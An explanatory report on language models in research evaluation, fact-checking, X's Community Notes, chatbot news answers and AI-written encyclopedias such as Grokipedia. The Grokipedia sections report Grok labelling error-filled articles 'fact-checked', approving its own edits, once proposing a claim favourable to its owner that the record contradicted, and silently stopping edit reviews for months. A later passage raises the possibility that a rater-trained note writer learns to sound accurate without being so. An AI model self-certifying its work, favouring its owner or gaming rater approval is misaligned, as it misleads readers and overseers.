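A model may predict a result correctly only because that result was in its training data. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had models play the participants in 14 studies and checked whether the simulated answers supported the original finding. The F1 scores ran from 55% to 77%, but other researchers had already run replications of these studies, so the models may have been trained on the results. The same doubt applies to Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), who reported 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from the economics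 literature in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*. Their system did worse on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments covering 469 effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies not yet published or posted when the model's training data ended. However, the model consistently overestimated effect sizes, so it would be a poor guide to whether a published effect is too large.

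*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) has the strictest leakage checks. Vivalt gave models economists' preregistered study plans and tested the models only on results released after their training data ended. The models had no web access. She also searched for earlier disclosures of the results, such as conference talks, and asked the models to report any results they remembered. They reported none for the papers in the study but did recall some from papers she had already excluded, which suggests that asking can detect leakage.

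GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on 862 questions from 21 papers. Most of the real effects were also small, so a guess of zero would often have been close. Average squared error is a fairer measure, and on it Astra clearly did better than two simple rules. Its score was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for a guess based on the other papers' average and 0.040 for always guessing zero. Its forecasts may be less accurate for studies with vague plans, because Vivalt chose papers with detailed plans and could only score outcomes that she could match to a reported result.

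Models can also give believable answers and still get the effect wrong. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small, older models simulate 59,508 real participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The simulated answers were about as close to the real ones as those from simple regression models. But when estimating how much the messages changed people, the models made errors about twice as large as the regression models did, and their errors were larger for what people did than for what they believed. Brushing reminders are meant to change what people do, so the council should be especially wary of a simulated trial of them.

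### What the critics object to

Youyou, Yang and Uzzi later trained a model on 388 papers and used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. Crockett and colleagues objected in *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023), and two of them set out the argument in *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*, published in AI Snake Oil.

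They argue that the model learns surface features of the text. These features differ between subfields, and many of the 14,000 papers came from journals and subfields unlike those in the training set. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, 2023) also found that the training data contained duplicate papers and that the predictions tracked writing style.

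The errors could then unfairly affect some kinds of research. The modellers suggested using their tool on studies that are hard to repeat, such as those that last for years or need hard-to-find participants. Those studies probably look least like the training papers, so the tool could give them low scores just because their methods are unusual.

Crockett and colleagues also expect that if funders used the scores, authors would learn which phrases raise them and reword their papers without improving the research. A language model can now do that rewording in a minute.

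According to AI Snake Oil, the modellers defend their model by saying it still worked when they trained it on one subfield and tested it on another. Their 2020 paper also found no sign of bias by topic, journal or discipline. The critics answer that the training papers are too similar for this to settle the matter, because nearly all appeared in prestigious journals and seemed important enough for somebody to repeat.

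The competition's third round partly supports both sides. The predictions still separated stronger claims from weaker ones in a new field, contrary to what the critics' argument would suggest, but the probabilities became unreliable. Neither result shows whether the tools can be gamed, because the researchers had no score to try to raise when they wrote those papers. A user can check whether a tool is responding to wording by paraphrasing a paper's abstract, keeping the numbers the same, and seeing whether the score changes a lot.

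### When most findings hold up

As with screening abstracts, a tool's flags are less reliable when what it looks for is rare. Here, their reliability depends on the *base rate*, the share of findings that replicate. Suppose a tool looks for findings that won't replicate, with 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity, and a user runs it on 1,000 findings.

| | Half replicate | Four in five replicate |
|---|---|---|
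| Findings that won't replicate | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 375 | 150 |
| Findings that will replicate | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged wrongly | 125 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 75% | 43% |

The tool is equally good in both columns, but most of its warnings in the second are wrong because there are so many sound findings it can wrongly flag. It would be unfair to assume that a flagged author there has probably published a false result.

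A user who knows the base rate can adjust the tool's prediction for it. For example, if a tool trained on findings of which half replicate gives the reminder study a 40% chance, the odds are 2 to 3. If the study comes from a group where four in five findings replicate, the starting odds are 4 to 1 instead of 1 to 1, so the user multiplies by four and gets 8 to 3, or about 73%. This only works if the tool's signals are equally strong evidence in both groups. The base rate is also uncertain. In the study by Tyner and colleagues, it ranged from 42.5% to 63.1% between disciplines, and some of those figures are based on few papers.

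### What to do with a score

Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, told The New York Times (2026) that AI predictions pick up some signal but would have to become much more accurate to be used on their own. They may still suit modest uses where a wrong score would do little harm.

A funder can use scores to decide which findings to repeat first. The best candidates are usually findings that an expensive decision depends on and whose score is near 50%, since replicating those would resolve the most uncertainty. In a *decision market*, traders' prices help choose the studies to repeat. Refusing a grant because of a low score is much riskier, because sound work can score low and applicants would have a reason to game the tool.

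A journal reviewer who sees a low score can check the sample size more carefully and ask for the data and code, which would let other researchers at least redo the original analysis. SCORE's teams got roughly the same result for 91% of papers that shared both data and code, and for 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

A journalist can use the score as a reason to ask an outside researcher whether anyone has repeated the study, but shouldn't print it as a verdict. If the council can wait a few months, it could do something better than rely on any score: send the reminders to families at half of its schools, chosen at random, and compare how often children brush in the two groups.

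## Checking claims and rating sources

Most claims that reach a council come in leaflets, news stories and social media posts, and nobody can run a trial on each one. The checker usually just finds out where a claim came from and whether that source supports it. Language models now do this on a large scale. In June 2026, a single AI program wrote 52% of the correcting notes that readers saw on X (formerly Twitter), according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

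### From a post to a correction

Suppose a resident posts, "Tooth decay doubled next door after they stopped fluoridating. Only a fool would vote for that here." A checking tool first picks out the claims that evidence could settle, which here means the doubling but not the remark about fools. It also has to fill in what the post leaves out, such as which town, which children and which years.

The next step is to search for evidence. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes a program that checks posts on X. One model searches and another decides what to write, so a person can see what the search returned and how the second model used it. The search prompt specifies sources from across the political spectrum. The model also gets information about the post's author and how people reacted, which makes it less likely to treat a joke as a false claim.

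Suppose a search finds the claim that cavities doubled on twelve news sites, but eleven copied the twelfth, which had rewritten a press release from one dental clinic. Five of the clinic's 40 young patients had new cavities one year, and ten did the next. The twelve articles provide no more evidence than the press release. The tool can detect the copying by following links, comparing publication dates and looking for shared wording.

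Copying can greatly reduce how much evidence a set of reports provides. Suppose an outlet that investigated for itself would be twice as likely to report the doubling if it were true as if it were false. Twelve such reports would double the odds twelve times, multiplying them by 4,096 and raising a 50% chance above 99.9%. One such report and eleven copies of it would double the odds only once, raising a 50% chance to 67%.

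The tool then compares the claim with the clinic's figures. They show that cavities doubled among the clinic's patients, but not whether they doubled in the town, so the correction should include only what the tool found: "This figure comes from one clinic, where 10 of 40 children had new cavities, up from 5 the year before. The clinic did not examine other children in the town."

Finally, someone or something has to decide whether readers should see a correction. Li and Bakker's program wrote none for 29.0% of the posts it received because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and none for another 6.9% because it had too little evidence.

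### How Community Notes decides what to show

In X's Community Notes programme, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, users volunteer to write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if its rating is good enough.

At first, a Community Note on X needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". That rule let a large camp approve any note that flattered it. X also publishes the ratings and the scoring code, so organised groups can study how to game the scoring. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team behind the programme, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues explain that the team therefore looked for notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful.

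Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the general average, i_u is how lenient the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The formula's last two numbers represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the viewpoints match. Software finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings. It isn't given anyone's politics, but Li and Bakker report that the rater's viewpoint number closely tracks left and right. X uses only i_n to decide whether to show the note.

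In this example, raters judge two notes on the leaflet that linked fluoride to lower IQ but left out the dose. The dose note reads: "The review found this link above 1.5 milligrams per litre. Tap water should have 0.7." The other note reads: "Anti-science scaremongering. Fluoride is safe." We assume a general average of 0.4, equally lenient raters, and viewpoints of +1 for fluoride's supporters and −1 for its opponents.

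| | Supporters who rate it helpful | Opponents who rate it helpful | Viewpoint of note | Helpfulness of note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose note | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Scaremongering note | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The dose note's score is 0.50, and adding 0.4 gives the 0.9 that both camps awarded. The scaremongering note's score is 0.10, so 0.4 + 0.10 + 0.5 gives the 1 that supporters awarded, and 0.4 + 0.10 − 0.5 gives the 0 that opponents awarded. In the 2022 version, X showed notes that scored at least 0.40, so only the dose note would appear. If 90 of the 100 raters were supporters, 90% of ratings for the scaremongering note would be "helpful", which is enough to pass the old rule, but its score would still be 0.10.

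The real calculation also penalises large values, and in 2022 it penalised helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible. The penalty also keeps the scores of notes with few ratings near zero, which protects readers from flukes but delays good notes. The software then discarded raters whose early ratings had matched the outcome less than 66% of the time, along with some poor note writers, and ran the calculation again. These filters removed about half of the raters.

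Wojcik and colleagues tested the selected notes by showing Twitter users misleading posts, with or without a note. People who saw the note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's claim, and the effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. However, the notes had no significant effect on whether people judged the post accurate. The researchers suspect that some people accept that a fact is wrong but still think the post expresses a larger truth. Miller and colleagues cite later research in which reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note.

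The formula measures agreement, so a mistake that both camps share can pass. A correct note can also stay hidden because one camp won't accept it. Baxter and colleagues defend this, arguing that a note wouldn't inform people who think it unfair, and that the programme could lose their trust. They add that people who disagree about most things can often agree on a specific point, such as whether a video shows an older bombing. The council could probably get a note on the missing dose but not on whether fluoridation is safe.

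### AI note writers

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that language models write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Anyone can apply, but a new writer has to pass tests on its latest 50 notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass an abuse filter, and enough must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will find a note relevant and free of opinion. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started the tests and 32 of them had published notes.

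After that, X limits how many notes each writer may publish a day according to its hit rate, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus those rated unhelpful, divided by all its recent notes. A writer with 15 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful and 80 undecided has a hit rate of 10% and may publish 50 notes a day. At 20%, it may publish 500. X doesn't count undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, to avoid penalizing writers for picking obscure posts.

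The largest writer is the Community Writer, built by X's own team. It gets posts that users have flagged or asked about, and a model estimates which are likely to end up with a helpful note. Two versions of Grok, the company's language model, research these posts and draft notes. Other models then reject weak drafts, for example by comparing a post's picture with the one in the cited source. Once a note is up, the software checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if they are going badly. During four weeks in June, X's largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981, and X showed notes on 946.

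Two outside studies compared AI notes with human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the US think tank R Street Institute, covers all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts.

| | AI notes | Human notes | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that X showed, all writers | 18.0% | 8.9% | R Street Institute |
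| Median wait for a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours | R Street Institute |
| Notes that X showed, same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% | Li and Bakker |
| Helpfulness score from people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 | Li and Bakker |
| "Not needed" among less favourable ratings | 36.6% | 25.7% | Li and Bakker |

X showed fewer of Li and Bakker's AI notes partly because they came late. At the time, AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so when a post had both human and AI notes, the human ones usually came first. The AI notes therefore collected fewer ratings, which lowered their scores under X's formula. When the researchers counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones. The most common fault specific to the AI notes was correcting jokes and opinions that needed no correction. The AI notes had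 little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, and a smaller one among right-leaning raters.

The delay has since shrunk. On posts where the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. It produced 41% of all proposed notes but used only 22% of the ratings, which matters because volunteers' time is scarce. Among undecided notes, 54% had fewer than the ten ratings that a note effectively needs before X will show it. The Community Writer used fewer ratings partly because it deletes failing notes. These figures were reported by the people who built it.

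These results all measure whether raters approve of a note, not whether it is true. An earlier study found that 97% of the Covid-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate, but people had written those. One of the two Grok models was specially trained on what raters had found helpful. If it learned to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced without being more accurate, ratings alone might not reveal that. An outside group could check by having experts grade a random sample of AI and human notes without knowing who wrote them.

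A few operators now write a large share of the notes on X. Columbia Journalism Review once put the share of visible notes from eight AI accounts at 5% to 10% a day. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The AI notes have mostly added to the total, since X now shows 86% more notes a day than before AI accounts started writing them. Of the posts that get a helpful note, 30% have notes only from people. But if one program misreads a kind of post, it will repeat the mistake thousands of times. AI accounts also cite Reuters, the BBC and fact-checking sites heavily, so they depend on journalists to keep doing the original checking.

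### Chatbots and the news

Many people ask a chatbot instead of reading notes. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test the answers chatbots give. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, the study covered 2,709 answers, all from free versions.

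The graders found that 45% of answers had a significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and EBU (2025) reported major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other assistants were all below 25%. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier study to 37%, according to ASIS International.

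Results from 2026 depend heavily on the questions used. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions built on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. Chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time and did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. These questions suit chatbots because fact-checkers had already exposed the stories, so a model only had to find their work and rely on it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reports that several models repeated false claims even after the charity had published corrections.

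Chatbots did worse on election questions. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* covers a test in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI, the start-up that ran the test, graded the answers with its own AI model, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. It also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors. Few readers would notice, since *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links.

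The same test raises doubts about how well chatbots judge outlets. In 35% of their answers on foreign policy, they cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times. An answer about Russian policy may need a Russian source, but readers should be able to see who owns that source. People can also plant material for chatbots to find, and a model that can't tell a front site from a newspaper will repeat it.

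Li and Bakker's AI writer cited better-rated sources than human writers did. Its sources averaged 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.21 for human writers, based on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses outlets on their factual record. The ratings covered only 58% of the links in its notes and 38% of those in human notes, because many links led to social media. The clinic's press release wouldn't have a rating either. Ratings are a sensible way to decide which outlets to read first, but a well-rated newspaper can copy the clinic's claim as easily as a poorly rated one.

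In a 2024 trial by DeVerna and colleagues, people judged headlines with or without fact-checks from an early version of ChatGPT. The model identified most of the false headlines, but its fact-checks didn't make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks did. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure. The trial is a poor guide to the accuracy of today's models, which are much stronger and can search the web. Its finding about uncertainty may still hold, because readers can take "I couldn't confirm this" as mild support. A tool could reduce this risk by stating what it looked for and didn't find.

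### Tracking speakers and tracing claims

*Reliability tracking* covers a speaker's whole record instead of a single claim. Forethought proposes a browser widget that would do this for public figures. It would collect what a person has said in public, take a sample of dated claims, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would compare factual claims with primary sources, predictions with what happened, and promises with what the person did. Users would see a separate score for each type and could open the evidence behind it.

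Each claim might take thousands of tokens to check, and a good record of one person needs hundreds or thousands of claims. Forethought estimates that assessing a person costs anywhere from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. The high end is too much for one reader but little if many share it. A $100 assessment of a mayor, split among 20,000 voters, costs each half a cent. Notes on single posts cost less, at most 10 cents each by Forethought's estimate, which is a thousandth of a cent per reader for a post with 10,000 readers.

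Small samples can make the scores misleading. If 15 of a councillor's 20 checkable claims hold up, the score is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. Speakers can also raise their scores by saying only obvious things or deleting claims that turned out to be wrong, so Forethought would also track who says interesting things and who deletes old claims.

Its proposal for *provenance tracing* would record where every claim came from. The software would split documents into single claims and mark each as original or borrowed, and as factual or opinion. It would follow citations back to the original data and estimate likely connections where an author gives none. It would score each claim by the quality of its sources, lowering the score for conflicts of interest and for sources that only cite one another. A public database would store the results, and people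 could endorse or dispute each link. In the clinic example, the reader would see twelve sites linked to one press release.

Errors build up along the chain, so software that gets each link right 95% of the time gets all five links of a five-link chain right only about 77% of the time. Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier, but expects the system to be expensive at full coverage and most useful at large scale, which makes it hard to start. Forethought suggests beginning with a useful part, such as re-indexing Wikipedia or a large collection of papers. Chatbot answers without sources would count as weak evidence, which would give companies a reason to make their chatbots cite properly.

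### Vague claims, contested claims and libel

"Fluoride lowers children's IQ" could refer to the dose in tap water or to much higher doses. Forethought's best guess is that a rating tool should average the scores of the plausible readings, weighted by how likely each is. If 70% of readers would think of tap water, where the claim scores 0.2, and 30% would think of much higher doses, where it scores 0.8, the average is 0.38. But the average doesn't show why the claim is misleading. The tool would do better to show both readings, since a deliberately vague speaker can defend the safer one.

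For contested subjects, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust, or marking the claim as controversial. Choosing sources keeps the tool usable for everyone, but it may show each side of the fluoride dispute a different verdict. Marking the claim as controversial avoids that, but it gives people a reason to manufacture controversy. A tracker can limit these problems by stating what nobody disputes, such as what the toxicology review concluded and at what dose, and leaving the rest unscored.

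People with bad scores may sue the publisher. Forethought recommends a very transparent method and a clear statement that the ratings only report what the method produced. This probably helps, but a court could still hold the publisher responsible for a false and damaging rating. The risk varies by country. In England, a publisher who relies on truth as a defence has to prove the statement was substantially true. In the United States, a public figure has to prove the publisher knew it was false or had serious doubts about it. A small publisher can lower the risk by rating statements instead of people, showing the evidence next to each verdict, and inviting the speaker to reply before publication. It should also leave out private individuals, such as the resident who wrote the post about tooth decay.

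## Writing and maintaining an encyclopedia with AI

An encyclopedia has to cover a whole subject on one page and keep that page correct for years, while a fact-checker can stop after one claim. Wikipedia's volunteers have done this by hand since 2001. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's language model, Grok, writes and edits. Musk calls Wikipedia "Wokepedia" and promised a more neutral alternative.

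The table shows who decides at each step on the two sites.

| Step | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing topics | Any volunteer can start an article, and others can propose deleting it | xAI, which began with Wikipedia's most popular articles |
| Choosing sources | Volunteers, under public rules | Grok |
| Writing | Volunteers | Grok |
| Reviewing | Other volunteers, often after publication | Grok |
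| Correcting errors | Almost anyone can edit the page | Readers suggest a change, and Grok accepts or rejects it |
| Settling disputes | Volunteers argue in public, and administrators can step in | Grok's decision stands |

xAI had published no guidelines for how Grok reviews corrections, as Espinosa Wang (2026), in *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA*, reported.

### Choosing topics and finding sources

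Musk said his team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and "add, modify and delete", according to the US fact-checking site PolitiFact. xAI therefore relied on Wikipedia's readers and editors to decide which topics deserved a page in Grokipedia. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly the whole site, in the days after its launch. Grokipedia had about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but the Wikipedia versions of those articles drew 69% of English Wikipedia's page views.

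To write an article from scratch, an AI system has to work out what the article should cover. STORM, a system Stanford researchers published in 2024, first identified different perspectives on a topic by looking at existing articles on similar subjects. For fluoride, these might be the perspectives of a dentist, a toxicologist and a town official. It then generated questions from each perspective, answered them using web searches, and turned the results into an outline. Finally, it wrote the article section by section, with citations. Experienced Wikipedia editors found STORM's articles better organised than those from a simpler system, but warned that STORM carried over the bias of its sources and linked unrelated facts.

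FutureHouse, a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, built WikiCrow to write articles about human genes from scientific papers. In the lab's own blind test in 2024, experts found fewer unsupported statements in WikiCrow's articles than in Wikipedia's articles on the same genes. Genes are an easy subject in one respect, because few people campaign about them.

Grokipedia uses a much wider range of sources than Wikipedia, including less reliable ones. Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of sources whose reliability they have debated, and Triedman and Mantzarlis used it to grade both sites' citations. Sources that the editors call "generally reliable" made up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's. About 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one site that Wikipedia blacklists, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42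 times.

Using Wikipedia's own list to grade a rival whose makers reject Wikipedia's judgement is somewhat circular, and Triedman works part-time as a contractor for a branch of Wikipedia's parent foundation. But Wikipedia also did better on separate ratings that combine several expert assessments. High-scoring sources made up 27.4% of its citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's.

The studies differ on whether Grokipedia or Wikipedia relies more on academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's hundred most-cited and two among Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026), in *Epistemic Substitution*, found that academic work and journalism made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's, while user posts and publications from campaign groups and think tanks made up a larger one. They classified nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000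 pairs of heavily edited articles, which is a better method than sorting the top hundred websites. They collected the articles almost a year after Triedman and Mantzarlis did, so Grokipedia's sourcing may have changed in between.

Grokipedia also relies more than Wikipedia on what people publish about themselves. A contributor to Prospect found that 23 of the 98 citations in his Grokipedia entry led to his own website, compared with three of 29 on Wikipedia. Self-published pages can be out of date. Harrison's *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia* describes a man named Pruitt who had never updated his LinkedIn profile, so his entry gave him a job he had left more than a year before.

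### Writing and reviewing the articles

At launch, 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis measured how similar in meaning Grokipedia's articles were to Wikipedia's, and found an average similarity of 90% for articles with the notice and 77% for the rest. Some articles without the notice were also partly copied from Wikipedia. For example, the entry on an Indian power station reproduced Wikipedia's opening sentences, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

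Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, found that Grok was more likely to rewrite Wikipedia pages with many references and recent disputes, which are often the pages that Wikipedia's editors have worked on hardest. Judged by their outlines, the median rewritten article was about 4.6 times as long as its Wikipedia counterpart. xAI later shortened the articles. In one sample of politicians' entries, the average length fell from about 15,500 words in Grokipedia's first version to 6,500 in its second.

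Long articles give a model more room for mistakes, and a "fact-checked" label can't make up for poor checking. Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, describes the two Grokipedia articles about him in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). He reports that one merged him with a baseball player of the same name, giving him 19 years in the minor leagues. The other ran to 5,600 words, explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times and contained 32 errors, only seven of which seemed to be pure invention. Both were labeled "fact-checked by Grok".

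A typical failure of systems that search by name is to merge two people who share a name. This can be hard to spot for a reader who knows neither person, because each fact is true of one of them. Readers can look for dates that don't fit a single life. An encyclopedia could guard against the error by requiring the model to establish which person each source is about before using it.

### Which way the biographies lean

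Since Musk promised neutrality, several teams have tested Grokipedia for political slant. The early tests were small. Eibl and colleagues scored six pairs of articles from Grokipedia and Wikipedia and found that both sites mostly leaned left, though Grokipedia did so somewhat less. Hadad and colleagues compared opening sections in three subject areas, including US politics, and found broadly similar framing, with some differences in praise and in language about conflict.

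*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares 1,394 pairs of articles about government ministers and leaders from around the world. Four AI models (Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral) rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased, although the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings.

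They then compared the ratings with experts' descriptions of each politician's party. Grokipedia was most favourable to politicians from parties on the economic right, and less favourable to those from socially liberal parties. Wikipedia was somewhat more favourable to politicians from parties that support gay rights and immigration.

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, analyzed biographies of 1,614 Democrats and Republicans and reached a different conclusion. For each sentence, they used a classifier, a model that sorts text, to estimate the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's lean is the average of the first probability minus the average of the second. For example, Wikipedia and Grokipedia both report that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting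 abortion, but Grokipedia starts the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier's probability that the author supports conservatives was almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's.

In February 2026, 89% of the Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. Democrats' biographies hardly moved on average. That looks like favouritism towards Republicans until politicians' voting records come in. For the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos used a standard score of how conservative their votes were, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. In November, the gap between the two sites followed a line:

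shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × conservatism score

A Republican with a score of 0.5 moves right by about 0.18. A Democrat with a score of −0.6 moves left by about 0.07, and one near −0.3 hardly moves at all. The Democrats' movements cancel out, so they average close to zero. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

They also tested whether the biographies favoured Musk's allies. The biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his political fund had spent at least $100,000 moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out modest favouritism.

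The two large studies disagree about liberals partly because they measured different things. Koch and Posztos would count an admiring biography of a left-wing senator as a shift to the left, while Vlahos and colleagues would count it as bias in her favour. The classifier also can't distinguish an author who shares a politician's views from one who only describes them. If Grokipedia says more about a senator's liberal votes, its score may move left even if the article is no more favourable to her. The studies also classify politicians differently. One classifies Americans by their own votes, and the other classifies politicians from many countries by party, which misses those who disagree with their party.

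Both studies found that a politician's ideology affects their biography more on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. The biographies' lean rose about twice as steeply with the politician's conservatism on Grokipedia, and ideology accounted for 22% of the variation in the AI judges' ratings there, compared with 6% on Wikipedia. Neither team had people grade the articles. Asking readers from both parties to mark the slanted sentences in a few hundred biographies would help settle the disagreement.

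### Corrections that nobody answered

Grokipedia's readers can't edit pages themselves, but they can highlight a passage and submit a change, with any sources, for Grok to accept or reject. In the first months, the median decision took about three minutes. Grok also began making suggestions of its own, and by early 2026 these were more than three-quarters of the total, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of people's. Grok once suggested adding that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein never mentioned Musk, a day after the release of files that mentioned him several times.

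Grokipedia then stopped deciding on edit requests. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) describe noticing in the summer that some requests had been waiting for more than six weeks. To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, they submitted a change nobody could dispute, stating that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. That request also went unanswered.

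They then checked 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found essentially no decisions after 25 April, with 13,002 suggestions waiting. Grok might have kept changing articles by itself after it stopped reviewing suggestions, so they also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date and found no changes to the text. Spam was an unlikely cause, because 97% of the suggestions were factual corrections and Grok had been approving most of those.

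The public record of past decisions was also unreliable. When xAI apparently rewrote much of the site in March, the log could no longer match older suggestions to the passages they referred to, and it began listing accepted changes as rejected. It listed nine of ten approved edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales as rejected, although the article seemed to include them.

Adair reports that updates resumed in late September, about five months after they stopped. For most of that time, a reader of the SpaceX page would have had no sign that it was out of date. An AI-maintained wiki could prevent this by displaying a staleness score that rises with the time since the last check, and faster on subjects that change quickly. The SpaceX page would look stale within weeks, while a page on a medieval battle might not for years. The wiki could show a quality score too, but a person or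 another company's model should assign it. The "fact-checked by Grok" label on Adair's biographies shows that a writer's approval of its own work is weak evidence of quality.

Wikipedia's disputes are easier to follow because past versions and arguments are public, but they can still be unfair. Quillette (2026) argues that whoever rallies the most editors usually wins, which favours activists with time to spare, and that Democratic editors outnumber Republicans by about three to one. A few people also do much of the work on Grokipedia, where thirteen users made 42.6% of the human suggestions that DiResta and Robertson counted.

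### What Wikipedia allows, and what it could borrow

English Wikipedia has become stricter about machine-written text. In August 2025, its volunteers agreed that administrators could quickly delete obviously AI-generated pages that no person had reviewed. In March 2026, they prohibited using language models to write or rewrite articles. Editors may still use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own prose, or to help translate if they know both languages well enough to check the result.

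Adair thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia's research, if not its writing. His Wikipedia entry is about 700 words long and has no errors, but it emphasises trivial events, passes over bigger ones and includes no criticism of his work. He found that Grok was good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet, and says it can add context and balance. Two articles about one man are weak evidence, but an editor could test the idea without breaking the ban. She could ask a model what a page leaves out and where the evidence is, then read the sources and write the missing sentences herself.

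### When chatbots cite the encyclopedia

Grokipedia's contents can reach people who never visit the site, because AI systems cite it. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 count by Ahrefs, a web traffic analysis company, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had roughly 25 million, about 70 times as many. A chatbot that cited the SpaceX page in July could have given users an outdated account along with a working link to the page.

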